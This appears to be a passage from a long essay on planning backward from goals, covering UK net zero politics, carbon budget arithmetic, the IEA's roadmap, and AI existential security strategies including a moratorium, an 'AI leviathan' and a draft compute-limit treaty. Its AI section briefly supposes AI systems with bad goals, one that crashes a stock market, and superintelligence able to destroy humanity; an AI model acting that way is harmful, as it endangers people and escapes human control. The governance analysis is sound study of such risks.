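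Government economists still estimate a net benefit of £865 billion by 2050, compared with abandoning net zero. This includes £1,495 billion of avoided climate damage. Without it, there would be a net cost of about £630 billion. The economic case therefore depends heavily on how much people value preventing climate damage, much of which would presumably occur in other countries. However, the government's cost assumptions may be too pessimistic. Evans notes that its recent analysis assumed electric cars would never be cheaper to buy than petrol cars, although on average they already are.

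The government had not published a delivery plan for the seventh budget by mid-July 2026. It estimates that its existing plan would achieve an 84 per cent cut by 2040 if everything worked. The Committee is less confident, having found that even for the sixth budget, credible plans or plans with limited risks covered only about three-fifths of the necessary cuts.

### The end of cross-party agreement

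Conservative governments adopted net zero in 2019 and the sixth budget in 2021. The sixth budget went through a small committee without a full debate in the Commons. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party wins a majority at the next election. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) disputes the reasons for this pledge. Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, has also promised to abandon the 2050 target.

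All 85 Conservatives and all six Reform members who took part in the June 2026 vote opposed the seventh budget. Every Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, and Scottish and Welsh nationalist member who voted supported it. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a Conservative proposal for a repeal bill on 2 September. In October Andrew Griffith, the party's shadow chancellor and formerly the last Conservative government's Net Zero Business Champion, called net zero targets "harmful" (Holder, 2026, *Shadow Chancellor vows to axe red tape and taxes*).

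The main objections to the budget, set out in the Lords' motion of regret, are that it will raise energy prices, speed up industrial decline and move emissions to countries with dirtier energy. The objection about moving emissions has little support in the data up to 2022 but could become stronger as factories close. The objection about prices is partly right. Many large industrial users still pay over four times as much for electricity as for gas, which makes electrification expensive for them. But fossil fuels also carry a price risk. After the war in Iran began in 2026, energy and driving costs rose almost four times as much for a typical household with a gas boiler and petrol car as for one with a heat pump and electric car. The campaign group Carbon Reckoning, by contrast, is raising money for a legal challenge on the grounds that an 87 per cent cut is too small to meet the country's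 international obligations.

Any of these opponents could repeal the Act if they won an election, because repeal needs only a simple majority in Parliament. The Act also cannot ensure that a government chooses effective policies. But it does make it harder for a government to let the target lapse unnoticed, as Sweden's 2010 date for closing its reactors did.

The UK's pledge for 2030 shows the difference a legal duty can make. Under the Paris Agreement, the country promised to cut emissions by 68 per cent from 1990 levels, but the pledge is not part of the Act. In its delivery plan, the government projects that it will meet every carbon budget but miss the pledge, although ministers say they remain committed to it. The comparison is imperfect because the fourth and fifth budgets are easier to meet than the pledge. Still, ministers would very likely lose in court if they published a plan that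 missed a carbon budget.

Some of the steps no longer depend on the Act. Repealing it would not reopen the coal plants or cancel the contracts that guarantee wind farms a price for their electricity. The latest round of contracts covered a record 8.4 gigawatts of offshore wind, about half of the country's existing offshore capacity. Heat pumps and carbon removal have far fewer such commitments, so repeal would probably do most harm to the steps already furthest behind.

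## Global pathways to 1.5 °C and the IEA's net zero roadmap

Britain's net zero target, like many others, depends on a global calculation that starts with a temperature limit. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The lower figure was a political choice. Small island states had campaigned for it because they expected to lose land, and in some cases their whole country, at 2 °C.

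Turning the 1.5 °C limit into a plan takes four steps. Scientists convert the limit into a carbon budget, and modellers spread that budget over time as an emissions path. The modellers then divide the path among sectors such as electricity and transport, and set dated milestones for each sector. The International Energy Agency (IEA) took all four steps in 2021, and enough time has passed to compare its roadmap with what has happened since.

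### From a temperature limit to a carbon budget

Since warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, scientists can convert a temperature limit into a number of tonnes. Joeri Rogelj and colleagues set out a formula for this in 2019. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used it in its 2021 report:

B = (Tlim − Thist − Tnon − Tzec) ÷ TCRE − Efb

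B is the remaining carbon budget. The other terms, with values for the start of 2026, are as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tlim | The temperature limit | 1.5 °C |
| Thist | Warming that people have already caused, averaged over 2016–2025 | 1.24 °C |
| Tnon | Further warming expected from everything except carbon dioxide | 0.10 °C |
| Tzec | Warming that would still follow after carbon dioxide emissions reach zero | about 0 °C |
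| TCRE | Warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | 0.45 °C |
| Efb | Allowance for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost | 7 billion tonnes |

Tnon is positive even though the calculation assumes large cuts in methane, because burning less fossil fuel also reduces aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming.

Subtracting the temperature terms from the limit leaves 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 − 0 = 0.16 °C. Dividing by 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives about 356 billion tonnes, and subtracting the feedbacks leaves 349 billion. But historical warming (T_hist) is a ten-year average, so this budget starts in the middle of the decade, and people emitted another 213 billion tonnes before the decade ended. That leaves about 136 billion. The published estimate is 130 billion, and the difference probably comes from rounding in the values above.

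This is the budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C. For an 83 per cent chance, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* gives only 30 billion tonnes, which the world was due to use up during 2026. Better or worse progress on methane and other pollutants could raise or lower the budget by around 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the entire budget.

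The IPCC's equivalent figure, counted from the start of 2020, was 500 billion tonnes. Emissions over the next six years account for about 250 billion of the 370 billion tonne drop to 130 billion. Most of the rest comes from scientific revisions, mainly a higher estimate of the warming that aerosols have offset. Revisions can also raise the estimate. According to Climate Change Tracker, it stayed at 130 billion tonnes between 2025 and 2026, despite another 42 billion tonnes of emissions, because human-caused warming was slightly lower than expected.

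Of the cases so far, this one has the best-understood relation between its end state and something people can measure today. The relation is still imprecise, and an error of 100 billion tonnes matters much more now that the carbon budget is 130 billion tonnes than when it was 500 billion.

### The straight-line case

The simplest path is a straight line from today's emissions down to zero. On a graph, total emissions are the area of a triangle, which is half the starting rate multiplied by the number of years. Setting this equal to the budget gives:

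years to zero = 2 × budget ÷ current annual emissions

If emissions start at 40 billion tonnes a year and fall in a straight line to zero, the remaining budget of 500 billion tonnes allows 2 × 500 ÷ 40 = 25 years. Counting from the start of 2020, emissions would have to reach zero by 2045. If they did not fall at all, the budget would run out in 12.5 years.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes. This is slightly more than Climate Change Tracker's estimate, but the choice between the two makes little difference. The Global Carbon Project also projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes.

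| Budget (billion tonnes) | Annual emissions (billion tonnes) | Years to zero | Cut needed each year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, from 2020 | 40 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 130, from 2026 | 42 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| 150, November 2026 estimate | 43.3 | 6.9 | 6.2 |

Global emissions fell by about 2 billion tonnes in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy. To stay within the carbon budget estimated that year, emissions would have had to fall by almost that much every year. The latest budget requires annual cuts more than three times as large, which would have to be complete in the early 2030s. Cars, boilers and steelworks last far longer than that, so staying within the budget would mean scrapping much of the equipment now in use before it wears out.

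### How cost-minimising models choose a path

Most emissions pathways in IPCC reports come from integrated assessment models, which are computer models of energy, land use and the economy in several world regions. The modeller enters assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of each technology, together with a limit on warming or total emissions. The program then searches for the cheapest combination of technologies that stays within the limit.

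Many of these models solve for every decade of the century at once, so a limit in 2100 affects what gets built in 2030. Quist found that most backcasters had no specific tools for the backward step, but in these models it is a formal calculation that anyone with the model can repeat.

To compare costs in different years, modellers commonly discount future costs by about 5 per cent a year, so $100 spent 50 years from now counts as about $9 today. If a model allows carbon dioxide removal in 2070, its pathways therefore tend to rely on that instead of expensive cuts now. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues found in 2019 that, under a 2 °C budget, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 2 per cent more than doubled the initial carbon price and reduced later net removals by about 300 billion tonnes.

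Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the world can emit another 500 billion tonnes, but keeps emitting 40 billion a year for ten years and then cuts emissions steadily to zero over the next 25. It emits 400 billion tonnes in the first period and 500 billion in the second, exceeding the limit by 400 billion. A modeller who keeps the limit fixed can make the final cuts faster or remove the excess later, but if neither is possible, the model has no solution.

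For years, the main method of carbon dioxide removal in the models was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station burns them, and the operator captures the gas and buries it. Cost-minimising models tended to select BECCS because it supplied energy as well as removing carbon dioxide. In scenarios for the IPCC's 2014 report, ruling out all carbon capture raised the typical cost of meeting a strict climate target by 138 per cent among the models that could still find a solution.

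The form of the limit mattered too. Modellers often set it for the year 2100, which let temperatures or concentrations exceed it earlier, provided that removals brought them back down by then. This temporary excess is called overshoot.

### The objection to relying on removal

The climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters criticized this reliance in *Science* in 2016, pointing out that the models assumed enormous removals by technologies that hardly existed. The crops for BECCS would typically need an area one to two times the size of India, in competition with food. If governments counted on future removal and it did not work, the extra carbon dioxide would already be in the atmosphere, and the people worst affected would mostly be poor and have had little say. Anderson and Peters called the technologies "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" and wanted governments to plan as if the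 technologies would not work at scale.

Klaus Lackner, who works on capturing carbon dioxide from air, replied with colleagues that this would sideline options the world might need. Anderson and Peters had not opposed research into removal. The disagreement was mainly about whether a plan should include a method before anyone has shown it works at the necessary scale.

Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues found in 2018 that changes in diet and lifestyle, faster electrification and deeper cuts in other gases could greatly reduce the need for BECCS. Even with all these options combined, new forests removed about 400 billion tonnes. In 2019, Rogelj and several leading modellers proposed designing scenarios around the peak temperature, the date of net zero and the amount of removal afterwards, instead of a target for 2100. They thereby conceded an important part of the objection, that the old design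 had produced some of the large removals.

Deployment since then has also supported Anderson and Peters. According to the Global Carbon Project, removal methods other than conventional ones such as planting trees now offset about 2 million tonnes of CO2 a year, less than the world emits from fossil fuels in 30 minutes. It is much harder to show that the promise of removal caused governments to delay, because many would probably have cut emissions slowly anyway.

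### Whether pathways shape politics

Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the relation between climate science and politics, made a broader argument in 2017 and 2018. The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but neutral about it. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired its group on cutting emissions, had compared the IPCC's experts in a 2014 article with Jan Minx to mapmakers who chart the possible routes for politicians to navigate.

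Beck and Mahony argued that climate pathways help to create the futures they describe. Modellers included bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) in a large share of their ambitious scenarios, which made it look like a normal part of climate policy before there had been much public debate about it. The same scenarios helped to keep strict temperature limits credible during the Paris negotiations. Beck and Mahony therefore thought the IPCC should be more open about the political choices in pathways and assess a wider range of them.

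Modellers generally answer that a scenario explores what would follow from its assumptions, and that they publish many scenarios to avoid prescribing one. That is a fair account of their intentions, but politicians can choose only from the scenarios available, and for a time nearly all the ambitious ones included bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS).

The range of pathways had widened by 2018, when the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C highlighted four contrasting ones. One used no bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), because energy demand fell by about a third between 2010 and 2050. Another used BECCS to remove nearly 1,200 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2100, while energy demand grew by more than 40 per cent. Like the four Tyndall scenarios for Britain, these pathways met the same target with very different societies, and people may not prefer the route that a model finds cheapest.

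### Energy and income in the IPCC's scenarios

Global scenarios also include future income levels for each region. In a 2024 study in *Climate Policy*, Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman examined these levels in 556 scenarios from the IPCC's latest assessment. They found that in 2050 income per person would still be below the world average in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, West Asia and the rest of Asia. These regions have about 60 per cent of the world's people. The scenarios had similar gaps in energy use and the consumption of goods. Poorer regions would also bear much of the burden of removing carbon dioxide.

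In the scenarios reviewed in a 2022 study by Jason Hickel and Aljoša Slameršak, people in rich countries would on average still use more than twice as much energy in 2050 as people in poor ones. This comparison gives a better idea of the size of the gap than the fact that some regions are below average, which is true in any unequal world.

Modellers reply that the income gaps mostly come from standard projections of population and economic growth, which they enter before adding any climate policy. In the most widely used projection, which extends historical trends, poor countries grow faster than rich ones but do not catch up by 2050. Modellers also distinguish where emissions are cut from who pays. A model may replace a coal plant in India because that is cheap, but rich countries could still pay for it. The IPCC acknowledges that most of its scenarios make no explicit assumptions about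 global equity.

These replies explain the result but don't remove the difficulty. Large gaps in energy use became part of the end state because modellers took growth rates as given, not because anyone chose them as a goal. Some models also weight regions so that the program does not move income from rich to poor, which it would otherwise do on a huge scale. This is a reasonable way to study energy costs, but it leaves an Indian or Nigerian planner little reason to accept the resulting path as a fair division of the budget, and the path will not work without such countries.

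### The IEA's roadmap

Governments of oil-importing countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the first oil crisis, to protect their energy supplies. In 2006 it began publishing scenarios for limiting carbon dioxide, and in May 2021 it released *Net Zero by 2050*, a roadmap with more than 400 milestones.

The roadmap used the same 500-billion-tonne budget as the straight-line example. Energy and industry would emit about 460 billion tonnes between 2020 and 2050, and land use about 40 billion. Annual energy emissions would fall from 34 billion tonnes in 2020 to 21 billion in 2030 and net zero in 2050. Removal would be fairly small, at 1.9 billion tonnes in 2050.

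The IEA derived many milestones from how long equipment lasts, as the Dutch transport researchers had. If hardly any petrol cars are to be on the road in 2050, the last new ones have to be sold by about 2035, so electric cars must already have a large share of the market in 2030. Electric cars and heat pumps cut emissions much more if the electricity is clean, so power stations would have to change early, with rich countries reaching net zero electricity in 2035 and the whole world in 2040.

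The roadmap's most controversial milestone, and its earliest, was that no new oil and gas fields would be developed beyond those already approved in 2021. Saudi Arabia's energy minister called the roadmap a sequel to the film *La La Land*. New fields were unnecessary in the roadmap because oil use would fall from about 90 million barrels a day in 2020 to 24 million in 2050, which existing fields could supply even as their output declined.

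The IEA acknowledged weaknesses in its roadmap. Almost half of the emission cuts in 2050 would come from technologies that were still at the prototype or demonstration stage. Although each milestone had a date, the IEA cannot order anyone to meet it and can only publish the results.

### Milestones against the record

The roadmap's early milestones and some of those for 2030 can now be compared with what people have built and bought.

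| Milestone | Recent record |
|---|---|
| No newly approved oil and gas fields after 2021 | Approvals continued, including Willow in Alaska (2023) and Whiptail off Guyana (2024) |
| No newly approved coal plants without carbon capture after 2021 | China alone began building about 95 gigawatts in 2024 |
| No sales of new fossil fuel boilers from 2025 | Households in many countries still buy them |
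| 630 gigawatts of solar power added in 2030 | About 600 gigawatts in 2024 |
| 390 gigawatts of wind power added in 2030 | About 117 gigawatts in 2024 |
| 60 per cent of new cars electric in 2030 | More than 25 per cent expected in 2026 |
| Coal use cut by more than half between 2020 and 2030 | Coal emissions expected to rise by 0.6 per cent in 2026 |

Solar power almost reached the roadmap's 2030 milestone six years early. China alone added about 315 gigawatts in 2025, half the global additions the roadmap set for 2030. The IEA expects renewables to overtake coal as the largest source of electricity in 2026 (*Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*). However, RFF's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) puts wind and solar at nearly 15 per cent of electricity in 2024, compared with the roadmap's target of about 40 per cent by 2030.

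The figure for cars comes from *Energy Transition Monitor 2026*, published in September 2026 by the Energy Transitions Commission (ETC), a coalition of companies and other organisations. To reach 60 per cent by 2030, the electric share would have to grow by about 24 per cent a year. That is slower than its average growth since 2020, when the share was about 5 per cent. But market shares usually grow more slowly as they get larger, so the milestone looks possible but unlikely.

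The world has fallen furthest behind the roadmap where it requires people to stop existing activities. Manufacturers can sell more solar panels without any coal plants closing, and for several years the world has mostly added clean energy on top of fossil fuels. ETC finds that clean electricity met only about 40 per cent of the growth in energy demand in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that solar, wind and electric cars now offset around two-thirds of the emissions that rising demand would otherwise cause. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, but largely because the conflict in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz reduced oil use.

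The milestones also depend on one another. With oil demand still above 100 million barrels a day, a ban on new fields would cause unintended shortages. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, said in March 2025 that the world needed investment in oil and gas production because existing fields were declining. His statement is consistent with the original calculation, in which new fields were unnecessary only if demand fell quickly, though critics of the roadmap took it as a retreat. But this condition makes the milestone on new fields much less useful as an instruction to an oil company, which can always reply that demand has not fallen.

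### What the IEA did about overshoot

The IEA updated the roadmap as the world fell behind the original pathway. In the 2023 version, rich countries reach net zero by around 2045, China around 2050 and other developing countries well after that. These staggered dates partly addressed criticism of the roadmap on equity grounds, while still keeping the overshoot of 1.5 °C small.

By 2025, exceeding 1.5 °C had become inevitable, according to the IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot*. In the revised scenario, warming passes 1.5 °C in about 2030, peaks at around 1.65 °C in about 2050 and falls back below 1.5 °C by 2100. Energy emissions have to drop from 38 billion tonnes in 2024 to around 18 billion in 2035. The agency also considers some reliance on carbon removal unavoidable, although the technologies are expensive and unproven at scale.

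The IEA kept the scenario's name, its net zero date and the 1.5 °C figure, but changed the figure's meaning from a level that warming should barely exceed to one that it should return to. Sweden made a comparable change when it replaced "renewable" with "fossil-free", but its new goal was easier to meet, while the IEA's still requires extremely rapid cuts.

Lowering temperatures by 0.15 °C for the return would take net removals of roughly 330 billion tonnes, or nearly eight years of current emissions, based on the budget formula's 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Lower methane emissions could provide some of the cooling instead, and scientists are not sure that removing a tonne cools the planet exactly as much as emitting one warms it. Even so, the agency now relies on the kind of future removal that Anderson and Peters warned about, partly because governments did not make the early cuts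 the two had called for.

In Scoop's *Big Miss By The IEA In Latest WEO Report*, Stephan Singer of Climate Action Network accuses the IEA of "backsliding" and of no longer making 1.5 °C central to its analysis. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute that advises vulnerable countries, was more favourable and found the IEA's scenario similar to its own most ambitious one. In the institute's scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7 °C and then falls to about 1.2 °C by 2100, lower than in the IEA's. If both scenarios are achievable, the IEA has chosen an end state for 2100 that is not the best still available.

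The agency published its newest *World Energy Outlook*, its main annual report, in November 2026. Evans (2026) explains in Carbon Brief that the net zero scenario still works backwards from 1.5 °C in 2100, but warming in the scenario now reaches 1.7 °C and stays above 1.5 °C for decades. The world is on course for at least 2.4 °C this century.

The scenarios' projected warming is much closer together in 2050. IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)* gives 2 °C for current policies, 1.9 °C for policies that governments have firmly developed, and just below 1.7 °C for net zero. Planners could not tell from temperatures in the next few years which path the world was on, so they have to track emissions and milestones.

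### Pressure from the United States

The United States government wants the IEA to stop publishing the scenario. In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, a former gas executive, threatened to pull the country out of the agency over forecasts he considered too optimistic about the move away from fossil fuels. He preferred reform to withdrawal at the time, according to *US Threatens to Abandon IEA Over Green-Leaning Energy Forecasts* (Natter, 2025).

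That November, the agency brought back its current policies scenario, which it had last published in 2019. The scenario includes only policies already in force, and oil demand in it rises to 113 million barrels a day by 2050. The Institute for Energy Research, an American group that opposes most climate policy, welcomed this as a move in the right direction. The timing suggests that American pressure had some influence, but such a scenario is also useful because it gives planners a baseline for judging how much a new policy would change.

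Wright was not satisfied, and in February 2026 he told a Paris conference that a net zero scenario was "ridiculous" and "never going to happen" (Le Gentil and Camut, *US threatens to quit International Energy Agency*, 2026). Two days later, he gave the agency a year to drop its support for net zero goals (Reuters, *Europe Recommits to Net Zero Emissions Despite US Threat to Leave IEA*, 2026). The United States provides about 14 per cent of the IEA's budget. Birol would not say that week whether the scenario would continue (Industrial Info, *US threatens to leave International Energy Agency over climate focused forecasts*). European governments restated their commitment to cleaner energy.

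Robinson designed backcasting partly to find out whether a desirable future is still feasible, and the IEA has used its scenario to do this. By repeating the calculation each year, the agency could tell governments when staying close to 1.5 °C was no longer feasible and what returning to it would now require. Neither can be learned from forecasts of current policy. Wright judges the scenario as a forecast, and it would be a bad one, since the world is heading for at least 2.4 °C.

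The scenario was still in the *Outlook* of November 2026, three months before Wright's deadline.

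## AI success defined as the absence of catastrophe

The IEA works backward from a temperature, which scientists can measure. Writers on AI safety more often start from a disaster that must not happen, and define success as a lasting condition in which that disaster is very unlikely. The philosopher Toby Ord called this condition existential security in *The Precipice* (2020). Aird (2020), in *What is existential security?*, summarizes it as a state in which the total existential risk across all time is low.

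Ord thinks people have to survive the immediate dangers and build institutions that keep later dangers small. He considers zero risk an impossible target, so he proposes that humanity set a "risk budget" for its entire future and use it up very slowly.

Existential security is easy to agree on as a negative end state, because people with very different hopes for the future mostly want humanity to survive. But it gives no guidance on what to aim for beyond survival, a question William MacAskill addresses with his idea of viatopia.

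### The arithmetic of lasting survival

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is roughly 1 in 23,000. *Survival Strategies* (2008) gives the general result that, for any constant yearly risk above zero, the chance of surviving forever is zero.

Lasting survival is possible if the risk keeps falling fast enough. Call the risk in the first year r₁, in the second year r₂, and so on. Then:

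chance of never failing = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

If no single year's risk is 100 per cent, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. When the risks are small, the product is close to e^(−sum).

For example, let the risk start at 1 per cent and shrink by 2 per cent of its value each year. The yearly risks add up to 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5, and e^(−0.5) is about 0.61, so humanity has about a 61 per cent chance of never failing. *Survival Strategies* compares the risk over the whole infinite future to the risk over a fixed period at the starting level, which here is about 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years.

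| Risk | Sum of risks | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent every year | infinite | 0 |
| 1 per cent in the first year, then 2 per cent lower each year | 0.5 | 61 per cent |
| 1 per cent in the first century, then 10 per cent lower each century | 0.1 | 90 per cent |

The last row is Ord's own example. Its starting risk is about 100 times smaller than those in the other rows because it is measured per century.

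A falling annual risk of catastrophe is not always enough to make permanent survival possible. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of the first year's risk in the third and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero. But the chance of lasting a million years is about 87 per cent, which most people would gladly accept. Aird makes a similar point about constant risks. At 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years is only about 1 per cent. A planner therefore doesn't need to require survival forever, but one who chooses a shorter period has to state how long it is.

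### A risk that nobody can measure

Planning backward from existential security requires knowing roughly what the yearly risk is and how much each step would reduce it. Estimates of the total risk are easy to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites several in arguing for a treaty. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has estimated the risk at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25 per cent.

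These estimates are judgements, and none is a yearly rate. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe means about 1 per cent a year if the danger lasts ten years and about 0.1 per cent if it lasts a century.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not help much. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the world would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting through 298 years unharmed, so it would take about three centuries without a catastrophe to reject that figure at the usual 5 per cent significance level. AI would have changed completely by then, and if the figure were right, a catastrophe would probably already have happened.

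Some economists include the risk of catastrophe in their economic models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the danger of having a powerful AI model in the world, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts, but the first continues. This distinction is useful for comparing policies, but the results depend on how much safety research lowers the risk, which the paper acknowledges nobody has measured.

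*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that stopping technological progress is not necessarily safe. If some risky technology already exists, further progress can lower the risk by producing solutions and by making societies rich enough to pay for safety. The paper finds that risk is typically lowest when the rate of technological growth is above zero. Its argument concerns technology in general, so halting one especially dangerous kind could still be wise, but doing so would give up some safety benefits as well as money.

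Ord's risk budget is harder to apply than a carbon budget because nobody can estimate how much of it a new AI model uses up, whereas climate scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes. Planners therefore have to replace the risk with something they can count, and the usefulness of the budget depends on how closely that substitute tracks the risk.

### Three theories of victory

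Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in a 2024 forum post that existential security should be the central goal of AI governance. It wanted people in the field to state their theories of victory, meaning the conditions that would count as success and a strategy for reaching them. The group compared this to chess, where beginners often find it easier to learn one good arrangement of pieces than to memorise every trap.

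The group required an end state that reduces the risk to a negligible level for a very long time and leaves humanity free to choose its future later. The strategy must be plausible and guide action, which rules out simply getting lucky. It should also work under different assumptions about how fast AI advances and how hard alignment is.

The group's one numerical standard, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, is surprisingly weak. If the risk is constant, an expected 500 years means a 0.2 per cent risk each year, or about an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe each century, which few people would call negligible. The standard makes more sense for a temporary refuge in which people work out something safer, and the group's definition also allows for such a refuge.

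The post examines three theories without choosing between them. The first is a moratorium, in which countries agree to prevent AI development beyond some threshold indefinitely. This would keep humanity's options open, because people could lift the ban later, and they could still use less powerful AI. Getting every capable country to comply would be difficult, because each has strong military and economic reasons to keep developing AI, whereas nuclear weapons had little peacetime use. Convergence Analysis saw some grounds for hope in the nuclear test bans and in what it described as a decline in carbon dioxide emissions, although global emissions were still rising at the time.

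The group says that a moratorium would guarantee existential security if it succeeded. That condition matters because yearly risks compound for treaties too. A moratorium with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about an even chance of lasting 34 years.

The second theory is that an "AI leviathan", meaning a single well-controlled AI or an agency equipped with one, would stop anyone else from building dangerous systems. Whoever developed very powerful AI first might impose it on everyone else, or several countries might set it up together. Bertrand Russell made a similar proposal soon after Hiroshima, that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the atomic bomb to force other countries to disarm. Albert Einstein rejected such a policy as preventive war.

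A leviathan could enforce a ban much better than a treaty, but its builders would have to solve alignment first. If they made a mistake, it might be impossible to correct. The post also leaves open who would build the leviathan and whose interests it would serve.

Convergence Analysis suggests a rule for choosing between the first two theories. A leviathan is not worth attempting if the first powerful AI is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed. This compares one plan's chance of failure with the other's chance of success. Suppose the AI has a 40 per cent chance of bad goals and a moratorium has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. Under the rule, the leviathan is not worth attempting, even though its chance of success could be as high as 60 per cent. A fair comparison would use the chance of success for both plans and consider how bad each failure would be.

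The third theory is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments and companies would develop protective technologies, such as better cybersecurity and defences against disease, faster than the technologies that attackers could use. No technology would be permanently off-limits. But companies have little reason to develop technologies in that order, and it is often hard to tell in advance whether an invention will help attackers or defenders more. Scher and colleagues also expect that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, will be cheap to carry out and extremely hard to stop. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a while. Convergence Analysis thinks this theory might work better alongside another, such as a moratorium, than alone.

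### Few written accounts of success

Before 2024, people who worried about AI had written a great deal about failure but very little about success. Holden Karnofsky, who directed large grants to AI safety, described the lack of well-thought-out visions of a good transition as a "big vacuum". *What success looks like*, a June 2022 forum post by Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues, quoted him and sketched six ways the transition might go well.

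Hobbhahn and colleagues had serious doubts about all six scenarios. In two of them, people are lucky, because alignment turns out to be easy in one and the first very powerful AI happens to be aligned in the other. In a third, many technical and political safeguards work together and catch every failure. In another, an AI at a financial firm crashes the stock market, and governments respond with strict regulation, much as they did after nuclear accidents. One of the last two relies on cooperation between the United States and China, and the other on a government project with a comfortable lead over everyone else. They acknowledged that their sketches often lacked important counterarguments.

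A reader of the post wondered whether this kind of success would last. Extinction is permanent, but the reader was less sure that one aligned AI would mean the field's work was finished. The arithmetic supports this worry, because a good transition does not by itself make the sum of later risks finite.

Later that year, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people with knowledge of the field for their theories of victory, among other things, and received 107 responses. The organisation ran the survey because it thought a lack of strategic clarity was holding the field back.

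New proposals were still fairly general in 2025. Douglas (2025), in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, suggests using AI to improve how societies reason and coordinate until they are competent enough not to destroy themselves. He believes that societies above some threshold of competence could largely eliminate this risk, and that the threshold may be high. A planner would need to know how high it is and how to tell when a society has reached it. Even the field's working strategy was partly unwritten, so *Have we already lost*, a retrospective from April 2026, has to reconstruct the plan of two years earlier from its author's understanding. That plan was mainly to gain time through voluntary commitments by AI companies.

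### Working backward from no superintelligence

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is much more specific. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under their version of the moratorium, the United States and China would lead a halt that might last for decades.

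The draft's end state is a world in which nobody builds superintelligence until they can do so safely. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that capability, so the draft instead limits training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Each limit depends on rules about chips, because nobody can do that much calculation without chips.

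| Link in the chain | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| No superintelligence | Each country bans its development and any activity that materially advances towards it |
| Training limits | No new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, no further training of existing models above 10²³, and official approval for anything above 10²² |
| Declared sites | Within 120 days, all clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips are in declared facilities |
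| Chip tracking | Monitors follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared site |
| Inspection | Continuous checks at declared sites, with challenge inspections of suspicious places |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP as a level at which they did not expect models trained with 2025 methods to be dangerous, with some room for error. This was slightly below what developers were using for near-frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Many of these were freely available and no treaty could recall them, so the draft separately limits further training of them.

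The limit of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Running at half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do a little unapproved training, but a banned run would be very slow. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

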